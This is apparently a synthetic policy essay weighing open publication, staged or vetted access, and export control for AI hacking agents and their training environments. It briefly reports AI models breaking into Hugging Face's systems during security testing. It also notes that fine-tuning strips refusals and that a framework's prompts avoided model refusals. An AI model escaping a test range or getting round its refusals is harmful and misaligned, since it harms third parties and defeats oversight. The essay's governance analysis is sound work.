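# Should AI Agents That Hack, and the Environments That Train Them, Be Published, Restricted or Export-Controlled?

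## What is released, and the ways to release or withhold it

An offensive agent is a program that plans and carries out the steps of a network intrusion with little human direction. Universities, defence laboratories and companies build these agents, as well as training environments, which are simulated or emulated networks where agents learn by trial and error. The builders usually say the agents are for defence. A hospital, for example, can use one to test whether an intruder could reach its patient records, but a criminal could use the same agent to attack the hospital. Builders therefore have to decide who else may have their agents, and governments, which already control exports of some hacking tools, also have a say.

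### How a program learns to break in

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) describes the usual job as five phases: discovering the machines on a network, scanning them for weaknesses, exploiting a weakness to get in, gaining higher privileges to reach what matters, and reporting the findings to the owner with advice on repairs. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Tools already automate many individual steps. Choosing among them is harder because a tester sees only the part of the network found so far and cannot be sure that any attempt will work, and people who choose well are scarce and expensive.

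Reinforcement learning is one way to automate the choice of actions. An agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. Over thousands or millions of rounds, the agent adjusts its rule for choosing actions so that the total reward rises. Researchers call that rule a policy, or a trained policy once training ends.

NetSecGame, a training environment from the Czech Technical University in Prague, comes with an example task roughly like this. An agent controls an office laptop and a computer elsewhere on the internet, and its goal is to copy a file to that computer from a server on the laptop's network. The Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame Architecture*, the project's technical documentation, describes the state as a set of lists. They cover the machines the agent controls and the networks, machines, services (programs that answer requests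 over the network), files and firewall blocks it knows about. Actions add to these lists. A scan from the laptop adds the server to the known machines. The agent can then find the server's services, exploit one of them, find the file, and copy it out. Each action has preconditions. For example, the agent cannot exploit a service it has not found, or copy a file unless it controls both the machine it is on and the destination. The agent writes no code for any of these steps, and the exploit action just adds the server to the list of controlled machines.

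The sample settings in the guide to the Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame* give 100 points for reaching the goal and subtract 1 for every step and 10 for failure. The five-action route earns 95, and a wandering route of twenty actions earns 80. Learning algorithms usually widen that difference by discounting later rewards. They maximise

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the short route is worth about 61.5 and the long one about 4.7. Nobody has to tell the agent that scanning comes before exploiting. Attempts in the wrong order cost points and gain nothing, so training weeds them out.

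### Abstract simulators

Of the components that could be released, an abstract simulator is the furthest from a usable attack tool. Microsoft published the source code of one, CyberBattleSim, in April 2021. It models what happens after a first break-in, when an attacker who controls one machine tries to spread to others. Each machine has a set of planted vulnerabilities and a value, which the agent earns as reward for taking it over. Each vulnerability has a condition for when it applies, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password or control of the machine. The simulator runs no machine code, so it carries out no real exploits, and it does not model network traffic. On one sample network, the best possible attacker needs about 20 actions, while a human playing for the first time needs about 50.

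Microsoft presented this simplicity as the safeguard against misuse of agents trained in the simulator, writing that its "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems". But the same announcement listed the lack of realism as a limitation for outside contributors to address, so the safeguard lasts only until someone does. Some have begun to add realism. A descendant called C-CyberBattleSim fills its networks with statistics on services that real organisations run and entries from a public vulnerability database. To protect privacy, the project does not target or identify actual devices, according to its *Data Scraping* page. Statistics and public records are still far from working exploits, but the gap is smaller than it was in 2021.

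NASimJax, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes for speed instead. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, have the agent chain scans, exploits and privilege gains across machines whose operating systems and services start out hidden. They deliberately leave out the details of individual real vulnerabilities, any defender, the tricks by which intruders keep their foothold, and the theft of data. What remains is a large puzzle. The number of possible actions is

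machines × (scan types + operating systems × (vulnerable services + vulnerable processes))

and with four scan types, two operating systems, three services and three processes that comes to 16 actions per machine, or 640 on a network of 40 machines. The simulator runs up to 80 times faster than its most popular predecessor, at four million steps a second, and the agents need it. After a billion steps of practice on 40-machine networks, two standard algorithms solved about 37% and 15% of the test networks, and Simon and colleagues call neither a meaningful policy. A version with memory, which kept returning to the networks where it had most to gain, reached about 72% in one setting. They leave open whether any of this carries over to real networks. The main text of their paper names no safeguard against misuse, and the code carries the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

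The Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame* trains defenders as well as attackers. Its January 2026 announcement recommends the simulator for reproducible experiments, speed and flexibility, and it too names no safeguard against misuse. In April 2026, *NetSecGame v0.2.0* added a code of conduct and a security policy as part of an effort to welcome outside contributors. Such files normally govern how people take part in a project and report its bugs, and have little to do with how the code is used. CYST, the simulator underneath, counts "smooth transition of agents into the real world" among its aims. NetSecGame's documentation also lists an extension that runs the agent's actions on the host computer's own network, so a single repository can hold both a harmless simulation and the

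 means to act on a real network.

*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), a newer simulator that also trains both sides, includes an explicit responsible-use statement: the environment contains no operational exploit code, it cannot act on real systems, it models exploit outcomes only as probabilities, and users must not connect it to production networks. The first three are sturdier safeguards because they are properties of the software and don't depend on users' compliance, though anyone can alter open-source code.

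### Emulators and the simulation-to-reality gap

An emulator replaces a simulator's lists and probabilities with virtual machines that run real operating systems and software. CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, has a simulator and an emulator behind one interface. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) define every action in *CybORG* twice, once as a change of state in the simulator and once as a command that professional security tools carry out on the virtual machines. An agent can learn quickly in the simulator and then move to the emulator, which needs more computing resources. Their description of the design and tests mentions no safeguard against misuse.

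Their small experiment measured the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when an agent trained in a simulation is moved to a real network. They trained 21 agents in the simulator, on a network with three machines, until each could reach its goal within ten steps. Then they ran each agent ten times in the emulator. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of them succeeded every time, and four never did. One failure came from an agent that had apparently learned to rely on a quirk in the simulator's observations that the emulator did not reproduce. The target network was deliberately tiny and weak, and the simulator had been built to model it, so the result shows that transfer can happen, but not how well an agent would do on a company's network.

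*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network into a learning problem by deciding what the agent observes, which actions it may take, what earns a reward, and how to divide the continuous activity of hundreds of processes into turns. A flaw in either the simulation or the learning problem can produce an agent that performs very well in the simulator but unpredictably outside it.

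Hicks and colleagues want to narrow the gap between simulators and real networks, because a defending agent that has learned a simulator's quirks does not protect a real network. They also want more realistic simulated attackers, since defenders trained against crude ones turn out brittle. In 2021, Microsoft relied on this gap to keep CyberBattleSim harmless. Research that makes training environments more useful for defence will therefore tend to weaken that safeguard, whatever the researchers intend.

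### Tasks, logs, policies, frameworks and weights

Builders can also release what goes into an environment or comes out of it. A benchmark task is a piece of vulnerable software with an automatic check on whether the agent succeeded. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that newer benchmarks supply whole software projects in a running environment, while older ones offered only fixed data. A task does not attack anything by itself, but a benchmark can also serve as a training environment if developers use its automatic checks as rewards.

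Attack logs record what an agent tried and how the target responded. In Dreadnode's *Worlds*, a commercial generator of synthetic networks, recorded attack paths serve as either training data or tests. Logs from real networks, however, may contain passwords, internal documents and vulnerabilities that an attacker could use, according to *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026). Builders therefore have good reason to redact these logs, but *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) asks researchers to report enough of each run for others to see why an agent failed.

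A trained policy is a file of numbers that works only with the observations and actions it was trained on. Jankowski reports that policies do not transfer even between the fast and the detailed versions of NetForge RL, because the two present different observations. To use a NASimJax policy against a real network, somebody would have to write software that converts each abstract action into a working attack and converts the result back into the format the policy expects. CybORG's emulator does this kind of translation for a handful of actions. A policy and an emulator together are therefore much closer to an attack tool than either is alone, and a builder who judges each file separately could miss that.

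An agentic offensive framework is closer still. This packaged software connects a language model to hacking tools so that the model can run an intrusion, and attackers have already used such frameworks against real targets. It needs no separate translation step, since the model reads the tools' output and writes commands directly. However, much of the ability comes from the model, which the framework needs in order to work. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, a plain coding agent with no hacking framework solved an average of 92.3% of 104 benchmark tasks running on GPT-5.5, though two specialised frameworks still had an advantage in matched comparisons on earlier models. Withholding a framework accomplishes less when a general coding agent can do most of the same work.

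The last component is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Zhuo and colleagues point out that retraining on a small dataset can break a model's learned refusals, and that a developer has no effective way to update the safeguards on copies other people hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models. Weights need another program to run them, but such programs are easy to get. People also use the same weights for tasks such as making spreadsheets and answering letters, so a rule aimed at the weights' hacking ability affects all their other uses too.

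### Ways to release or withhold

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, programmatic and downloadable access in between. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and adds that benefits and risks depend on which components become public. For offensive agents and their environments the main options are these:

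| Option | Who gets what | Can the maker reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can download everything | No. Deleting the original leaves other people's copies in place |
| Partial or redacted release | Anyone can download some parts, such as a simulator without its trained policies | Not for the published parts |
| Delayed release | Everyone, after an interval for testing or repairs | Only before the release date |
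| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the maker has checked | Yes if the maker hosts the tool, no if users hold copies |
| Hosted access only | Users send requests to the maker's servers and never hold the tool | Yes |
| Export licence | Foreign recipients whom a government has approved | The government can stop further transfers but cannot recall copies |
| No release | Nobody outside the organisation | Yes, by releasing later |

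Whether a release can be reversed depends almost entirely on whether anyone other than the maker has a copy of the system. A company that hosts a system can update or shut down every instance if it finds a problem, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes in recommending gradual release. The company can also monitor users and cut off those who misuse the system. This arrangement is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

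Staged release has a mixed record. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while studying possible harms. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman considers checks on who may download a model unreliable, because approved users can share passwords or files, but still worth having as a barrier. The order of stages also matters. A developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing papers and the general design first, then opening hosted access, and releasing weights last, an order in which each step is harder to reverse than the one before.

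Unlike the other options, an export licence leaves the decision to a government. Many of the relevant control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree common controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A licence can be combined with vetted or hosted access, but it works badly with full publication because the US Export Administration Regulations exempt most software that its maker has already made public without restriction.

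### Three positions

Supporters of open publication would let anyone have the environments and agents, because defenders and researchers need them and attackers will obtain equivalents anyway. Supporters of restricted release would give the more capable pieces only to vetted users, at least at first, to give defenders a head start. Supporters of export control would require a government licence before such tools go to foreign recipients, as states already do for other dual-use goods.

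Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a released agent adds little to what attackers can already do, restricting it deprives defenders of some benefit and prevents almost no harm. If it adds a lot, the decision depends on how much attackers gain from it compared with defenders. Restriction also works only if copies have not already spread, and it is unclear how often a maker can withdraw a tool in time. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately to a software maker and allowed time for a fix before publishing, but when an agent can find flaws in anybody's software, there is no single maker to warn. Export control also raises a problem of definition, because a rule has to cover offensive agents without also covering the tools that penetration testers use every day.

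## The case for open publication

Researchers who build offensive agents often publish them and rarely say they are withholding them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; extended in 2026) audited 54 papers that each introduced an agent built on a language model. Twenty-one of the papers came with public code, and another six printed the prompts that steer the agent. Only four said that the code was being withheld or access limited for security reasons, and the remaining 23 did not mention release. In 39 papers, the researchers said their agent could help with the shortage of penetration testers or bring testing to organisations that cannot afford it, and in eight they said it could help prepare defenders.

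### The reasons researchers give

A fuller defence of publishing comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They built ARTEMIS, an agentic offensive framework, tried it against professional testers on a university's live network, and then released the code. They gave four reasons:

- Offensive agents serve defenders as well as attackers.
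- The release adds very little risk, because other agents are already public and new ones are easy to make.
- Regulators need evidence about what such agents can do.
- Science depends on work that others can inspect and repeat.

The main benefit they see is lower cost. Human testers are expensive and cannot test continuously, and closed commercial agents are "inaccessible to many". The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, or roughly $38,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, while the average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year.

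Lin and colleagues took the four reasons from two earlier benchmarks. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry, Dulepet and colleagues (2024) tested agents on tasks from capture-the-flag contests, where players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. They published both the tasks and their agent, and defended the decision. They cited a 2015 paper by Rad, who argued that restrictions can reduce the benefits of such technology more than the harms, since criminals can turn to black markets that law-abiding people do not use. They also wrote that governments wanted to regulate AI but often lacked systematic information about it. They conceded that public code cannot guarantee a reproducible result, but argued that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility".

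*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji, Menders et al., 2025) repeats the four reasons in a paragraph and adds some support. By then, AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had used *Cybench* in their own assessments, which gave the claim about evidence some practical support. *BountyBench* also tests whether agents can repair flaws, which helps defenders more than attackers. However, the three papers are not independent. Percy Liang, Dan Boneh and Daniel Ho co-wrote all of them, so the agreement reflects one research group's position over 16 months.

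A separate group, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), made much the same case in *HackWorld*, which released 36 vulnerable web applications for testing agents that use a computer through its screen, as a person does. They too cited policy, defensive research and reproducibility, and they called their benchmark "a natural progression rather than a novel risk" because similar ones had already been released. They added that it runs entirely inside sealed containers and does not target live systems.

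Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) wrote in *LLMs as Hackers* that criminals were already using language models, so "we cannot contain their threat anymore". They released their benchmarks, their prototypes and the logs of every run, partly so that defenders could learn to tell an AI intruder from a human one.

Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues disagreed. They reported in 2024 that agents could hack websites and exploit known flaws, but withheld the details of their work.

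### The precedent of Metasploit

Security specialists were arguing about open publication long before language models existed. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), practitioners favoured full disclosure, which means publishing flaws and attack tools openly so that defenders know about them and have to act. Software vendors and CERTs, the teams that coordinate responses to security problems, preferred to have flaws reported privately to the maker first.

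The practitioners' main argument is that secrecy protects existing attackers. If nobody discusses a technique that some criminals already have, they can keep using it against people who don't know to look for it. Small charities and town councils also will not buy commercial tools, but they can use free ones. And anyone can inspect open code before running it, which is important when a program will attack the user's own network. Happe and colleagues agree that operators must be able to understand and audit such tools, but add that attackers can also use open code to see which safeguards to remove. Closing the code hides less than it used to, however, because language models can now reconstruct much of a closed program's source code.

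Publishers of hacking agents cite Metasploit as their precedent. It is a free collection of ready-made exploits with the software to deliver them, and both professional testers and criminals can use it. *Cybench* compares its agent to Metasploit and to OWASP Nettacker, another free testing tool. It says the security profession knew attackers could use both tools but adopted them "because the benefits vastly outweigh the risks".

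The precedent is good evidence that security professionals came to accept open attack tools, but weaker evidence that they were right to, because widespread use does not show how many break-ins the tools enabled or prevented. A 2013 survey by Silic, which *Cybench* also cites, found that practitioners saw both benefits and harms in dual-use security technology, which is a weaker finding than that the benefits "vastly outweigh" the harms.

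Agents also differ from Metasploit, according to Happe and colleagues. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but the set was fixed and curated, and a human chose each target. An agent works out its own steps towards a general goal. The researchers compare building an agent to teaching a student how to break into systems, which was once controversial too. Writers on hacking courses concluded that defenders needed the training, but wanted it to come with codes of conduct, certification and supervision, and a downloaded agent comes without supervision.

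Exploits and agentic frameworks differ most in what happens after release. A published exploit loses value as owners repair the flaw it uses, but a published framework can gain value because anyone can connect it to a newer model. Happe and colleagues report that success rates for one framework, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. A framework's makers do not have to do anything for this to happen, and they cannot stop it.

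Publishers can reasonably reply that if the improvement comes from the model, as the strong benchmark results of a plain coding agent suggest, then the framework was never the dangerous part. But the results of Lin and colleagues partly contradict this. With the same underlying model, ARTEMIS did better than other frameworks on the live network, and it met no refusals where two others did. They attribute the lack of refusals to the design of the framework and its prompts, so a framework can still get a model to do things its maker tried to prevent.

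### How small risks add up

"The added risk is small" is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this measure for dangers that exist with or without AI, and gives cyberattacks as the example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, but finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

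The trouble is that every release changes what counts as existing. Suppose that R₀ is the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks before anyone published an agent, and that each new agent raises the damage by 5%. After n releases the damage is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

Every one of these agents passes a rule that permits any release adding less than 10% to the current level. Yet the damage has doubled by the fifteenth release and quadrupled by the twenty-ninth. A rule that capped the total at twice the starting level, R₀, would have stopped the fifteenth. The percentages are invented, but any steady increase, however small, eventually passes any fixed limit.

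Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make this objection about AI models in general. A company can compare its new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If companies choose the second baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk before they measure how much a new model adds. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, and the same is true of a published agent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is therefore stricter about open-weight models, and calls comparison with a developer's own previous open release "a slippery slope".

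The papers on offensive agents already form a series of this kind. *Cybench* justified its release partly by pointing to code that Happe and Cito had published in 2023. *BountyBench* then pointed to other released work and followed the reasoning of *Cybench*, and Lin and colleagues cited both. Ren and colleagues also pointed to Happe and Cito, along with two other frameworks. Some releases reuse parts of earlier ones. Eight of the tasks in *HackWorld* come from *Cybench*, and several agents in *BountyBench* are based on the one that *Cybench* released. Open science is supposed to work this way, but such reuse also lets capabilities accumulate. *Cybench* itself warned that its release might speed up the development of stronger agents.

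AI companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had created the same danger without equivalent protection, since its own contribution would then be small. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general but draws attention to this newer use of it. Counting releases that competitors have not made yet would be worse, because every company might then behave recklessly in the expectation that the others would, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns. A researcher's argument that somebody will publish the work anyway has the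 same weakness.

The objection applies only when releases improve on what came before, because exact copies of an existing tool add no risk, however many there are. But research papers nearly always claim an improvement, and Lin and colleagues present ARTEMIS as clearly better than earlier frameworks. Those weaker frameworks can't justify publishing what is new in ARTEMIS, so the argument for publishing that part has to rely on how easily somebody else could have built it.

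Publishers can also reply that the formula above leaves out defence. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the work on marginal risk that several of these papers cite, say that an estimate should anticipate how defences will change in response, including defences built with open models. If each release adds aₙ to the damage and helps defenders prevent dₙ, then

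Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + aₙ − dₙ

and nothing accumulates as long as dₙ keeps up with aₙ. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can get around the safeguards on hosted models. I.e., the fair comparison is with restricted access as it works in practice. This is the best reply to the cumulative objection, but it turns a logical argument into an empirical one. Publishing an agent gives attackers and defenders the same code on the same day, and defenders benefit only if they run it and then repair what it finds.

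Another reply is that one team's restraint changes nothing if everyone else publishes. This is often true, but a conference can change what a whole field releases. Happe and Cito list six leading security conferences that set ethics requirements for 2026 and reserve the right to reject papers that ignore them. One of the six, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they have reduced the potential harms or to list the harms that remain.

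Finally, somebody has to measure how risk accumulates, and public benchmarks are among the few ways to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists tracking risk across the whole field as an unsolved problem, partly because companies use different baselines. A fixed set of public tasks at least shows how much agents have improved since a given date. This is a strong argument for publishing benchmarks, but a much weaker one for publishing the agents. None of the ethics statements in *Cybench*, *BountyBench*, *HackWorld* and the ARTEMIS paper gives a level of total risk at which its authors would stop.

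### Weak agents do not stay weak

Several publishers have also justified publication on the grounds that their agents were bad at hacking. In *Cybench*, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks on a single unaided attempt, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. *Cybench* argued that this limited the risk from agents at the time. By December 2025, the same agent running on a newer model had scored 55% on the benchmark, according to Lin and colleagues.

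The best score in *HackWorld* was 11.1%, or four of the 36 applications. The score depended on how many steps the agent was allowed, and the same model solved six applications when Ren and colleagues gave it 100. Some newer models did worse than older ones, but they wrote that future models might be far more capable.

*LLMs as Hackers* similarly claimed that models without ethical filters that people could run on their own computers were not yet good enough to take over a machine by raising their own privileges. Two of its three authors have since reported that this has changed. Happe and colleagues write that small local models can now achieve competitive results, and that recent progress weakens the common assurance that prototypes are too ineffective for criminals to use.

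An agent's current weakness is a poor reason to publish it, because publication is irreversible. The low score may hold for a few months, but copies of the agent last indefinitely and work with later models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing again whenever a system's tools or abilities change materially, but nobody can recall a published framework if the new test shows that it has become more dangerous. Few authors seem to have considered this in print, as only two of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited said explicitly that better models would make their agent easier to abuse.

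The case for publishing can be made without the premise that agents are weak. *Cybench* admitted that agents might soon do much more damage than older tools, but was published anyway for the other reasons it gave. Lin and colleagues, who do not mention weakness, count their agent's ability as a benefit, because a freely available agent that finds serious flaws for $18 an hour is useful to people who cannot hire a tester. Attackers pay the same $18, so the argument depends more heavily on defenders making better use of the agent than attackers do.

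### Which releases the argument covers

The case for open publication is strongest for abstract simulators. Researchers need them to compare methods, and because the machines in them are imaginary, a better language model does not turn them into attack tools.

The case for publishing benchmarks is nearly as strong. Regulators can learn from them and other scientists can repeat the tests, without anyone publishing a new agent. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which measures whether models help with legitimate security work while refusing to assist misuse, released its tasks and code for lawful, authorised safety research but withheld any trained model or system for automating attacks. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could still practise on the tasks. Some benchmarks need more care than others. For *BountyBench*, researchers wrote a working exploit for each of 40 flaws in real software, though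 all of the flaws had already been reported publicly.

Publishing ready-to-run agents is the hardest to justify on these grounds. The sealed containers that Ren and colleagues rely on make sense for practice targets, but they do not restrain an agent once somebody downloads it and runs it against other systems. Happe and Cito treat agents as a separate problem for this reason and exclude benchmarks from their audit. Of the papers they audited, 91% described some protection for the researchers' own laboratory, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse by others.

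Reproducibility and evidence for regulators are also weaker reasons for publishing an agent, since reviewers and officials can examine it without everyone else having it. Full publication is necessary, however, to give access to defenders who have no money or connections and whom a gatekeeper might never approve. That is a serious reason, and the case for full publication depends mostly on it.

Happe and Cito released all their prototypes with *LLMs as Hackers*, but in 2026 they and Wachter recommended that researchers put the attacking components of their work behind controlled access. They still favoured open-weight models for defence.

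## The case for staged release and vetted access

Since nobody can recall published copies, supporters of restriction would start with limited access and widen it later. They also argue that if defenders get a capable agent some months before criminals get an equivalent, defenders can find and repair weaknesses first, leaving the criminals' agent less to attack. The case therefore depends on how long the head start lasts and whether defenders use it to make repairs.

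### What researchers hold back

The mildest restriction is to publish the work but withhold parts of it. For *Baselines Before Architecture*, the July 2026 study of plain coding agents, Kroda Labs published its test harness (the software that starts each target, runs the agent and checks the result), its prompts and settings, and a table with a row for each of 1,456 attempts. It released full logs for only two attempts, both redacted, and withheld the rest. It said this was to avoid handing out collections of exploit inputs "beyond what is required for reproducibility".

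Other teams can rerun the experiment and check the arithmetic, but they will find it hard to work out why the agents failed. If one failure in ten has a particular cause, two randomly chosen failed runs have a 19% chance of including it, while thirty have a 96% chance. Keeping the logs secret probably added little safety. The targets are practice applications that anyone can download, and a full pass with the best model cost about $70, so anyone who wants a set of logs can make one.

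Richard Fang, Yuxuan Zhu, Daniel Kang and colleagues withheld the prompts for their agent that exploited known flaws, at OpenAI's request, but offered them to researchers who asked. Keeping a prompt secret probably protects less now than it did in 2024. Kroda Labs' best coding agent solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with a detailed security prompt, compared with 70 in each pass with its ordinary instructions.

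### Strong agents in closed ranges

Withholding something is more useful when it is hard to recreate, as a highly trained agent would be. In a February 2026 position paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build such agents and restrict access to them.

They start from the economics of crime. A shortage of skilled people has forced attackers either to concentrate on a few valuable targets or to send generic attacks to everybody, and defenders have planned on that basis. Agents remove the limit because they can tailor attacks to thousands of targets and afford to fail at most of them. An attack pays when

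p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what a success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that a human attacker succeeds 10% of the time at $2,000 an attempt. Only victims worth more than $20,000 are worth the trouble. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time at $20 an attempt makes money on anyone worth more than $2,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that is much worse at hacking than a person can still threaten people whom criminals used to ignore.

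Zhuo and colleagues then go through the usual safeguards: filtering the training data, training models to refuse, editing a model's internal representations, screening its outputs and controlling access. They argue that all of these fail against attackers who run open-weight models or develop their own. They conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and that defenders need offensive agents of their own to predict how those attacks will happen. They call for benchmarks that cover the whole course of an attack, for agents that learn from practice instead of following scripted workflows, and for governance, since "teaching AI agents to hack is only defensible" if the ability serves defence. The governance proposal has three mechanisms:

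1. Builders test each version of an agent on standard measures of offensive ability and assign it to a release tier, which determines where and how it may operate.
2. Offensive agents run only in audited cyber ranges. These are faithful copies of real systems, isolated from the internet, with limits on the agent's tools and tamper-evident logs of every tool call and failure.
3. Builders turn what the offensive agents find into patches, tests and separate defensive agents, which detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They release the defensive agents and keep the offensive ones in the range.

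The same paper says that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", and that even restricted models can leak or be rebuilt by others. The two positions are consistent only if the restrictions are temporary and last long enough for defenders to turn findings into repairs. Zhuo and colleagues do not give the score at which an agent should change tiers or say who should audit the ranges.

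Keeping the released agents purely defensive would also be difficult. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) says that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. A test for a patch often contains an input that triggers the flaw in the old version, so it can help attackers target anyone who has not updated.

Ranges can also fail. According to the news summary *Cybersecurity & Protection*, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security testing in 2026. Vetting users would not have prevented this, because no outside user was involved.

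### How companies vet their users

AI companies now run vetted access on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the models it sells to everyone "block most cyber work". These models therefore refuse many honest penetration testers as well as criminals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained of such refusals across the leading models. The vetted programmes relax the safeguards for customers the company has checked, but keep the model on servers the customers do not control.

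In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

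In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme and created three tiers called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter identity and security checks, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. All three include Mythos 5.1, which had been open only to selected American organisations. Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 and costs the same, but lacks the cyber and biology safeguards, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

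OpenAI started with a wider group. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*.

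In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks and advanced research on vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) offered both to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, however, individuals could apply only for Blue, according to OpenAI's help pages. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needed a further approval on top of Red. Anthropic has thus opened its programme up while OpenAI has tightened the top of its own, and the two now look quite similar:

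| Access | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Authorised attacks and research on vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | The same, with a stronger model |
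| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Monitoring, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |

An organisation that applies to OpenAI fills in a form about itself and the security work it plans. Under OpenAI's terms for participants, it must vouch for its answers and report any later changes, and the person applying must show government ID. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

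Even after approval, the extra access stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. Users may test only systems that the organisation owns or has permission to test, and may not share or resell the access. The organisation must report suspected misuse and cover OpenAI's costs without limit if somebody sues over a breach of the terms. OpenAI can cut off access at any time without a refund.

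Both companies also monitor what approved users do. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, and approval for Daybreak does not include the option to have OpenAI keep no record of requests. These records help catch misuse, but they are also valuable to attackers because a penetration tester's requests can describe a client's unfixed weaknesses.

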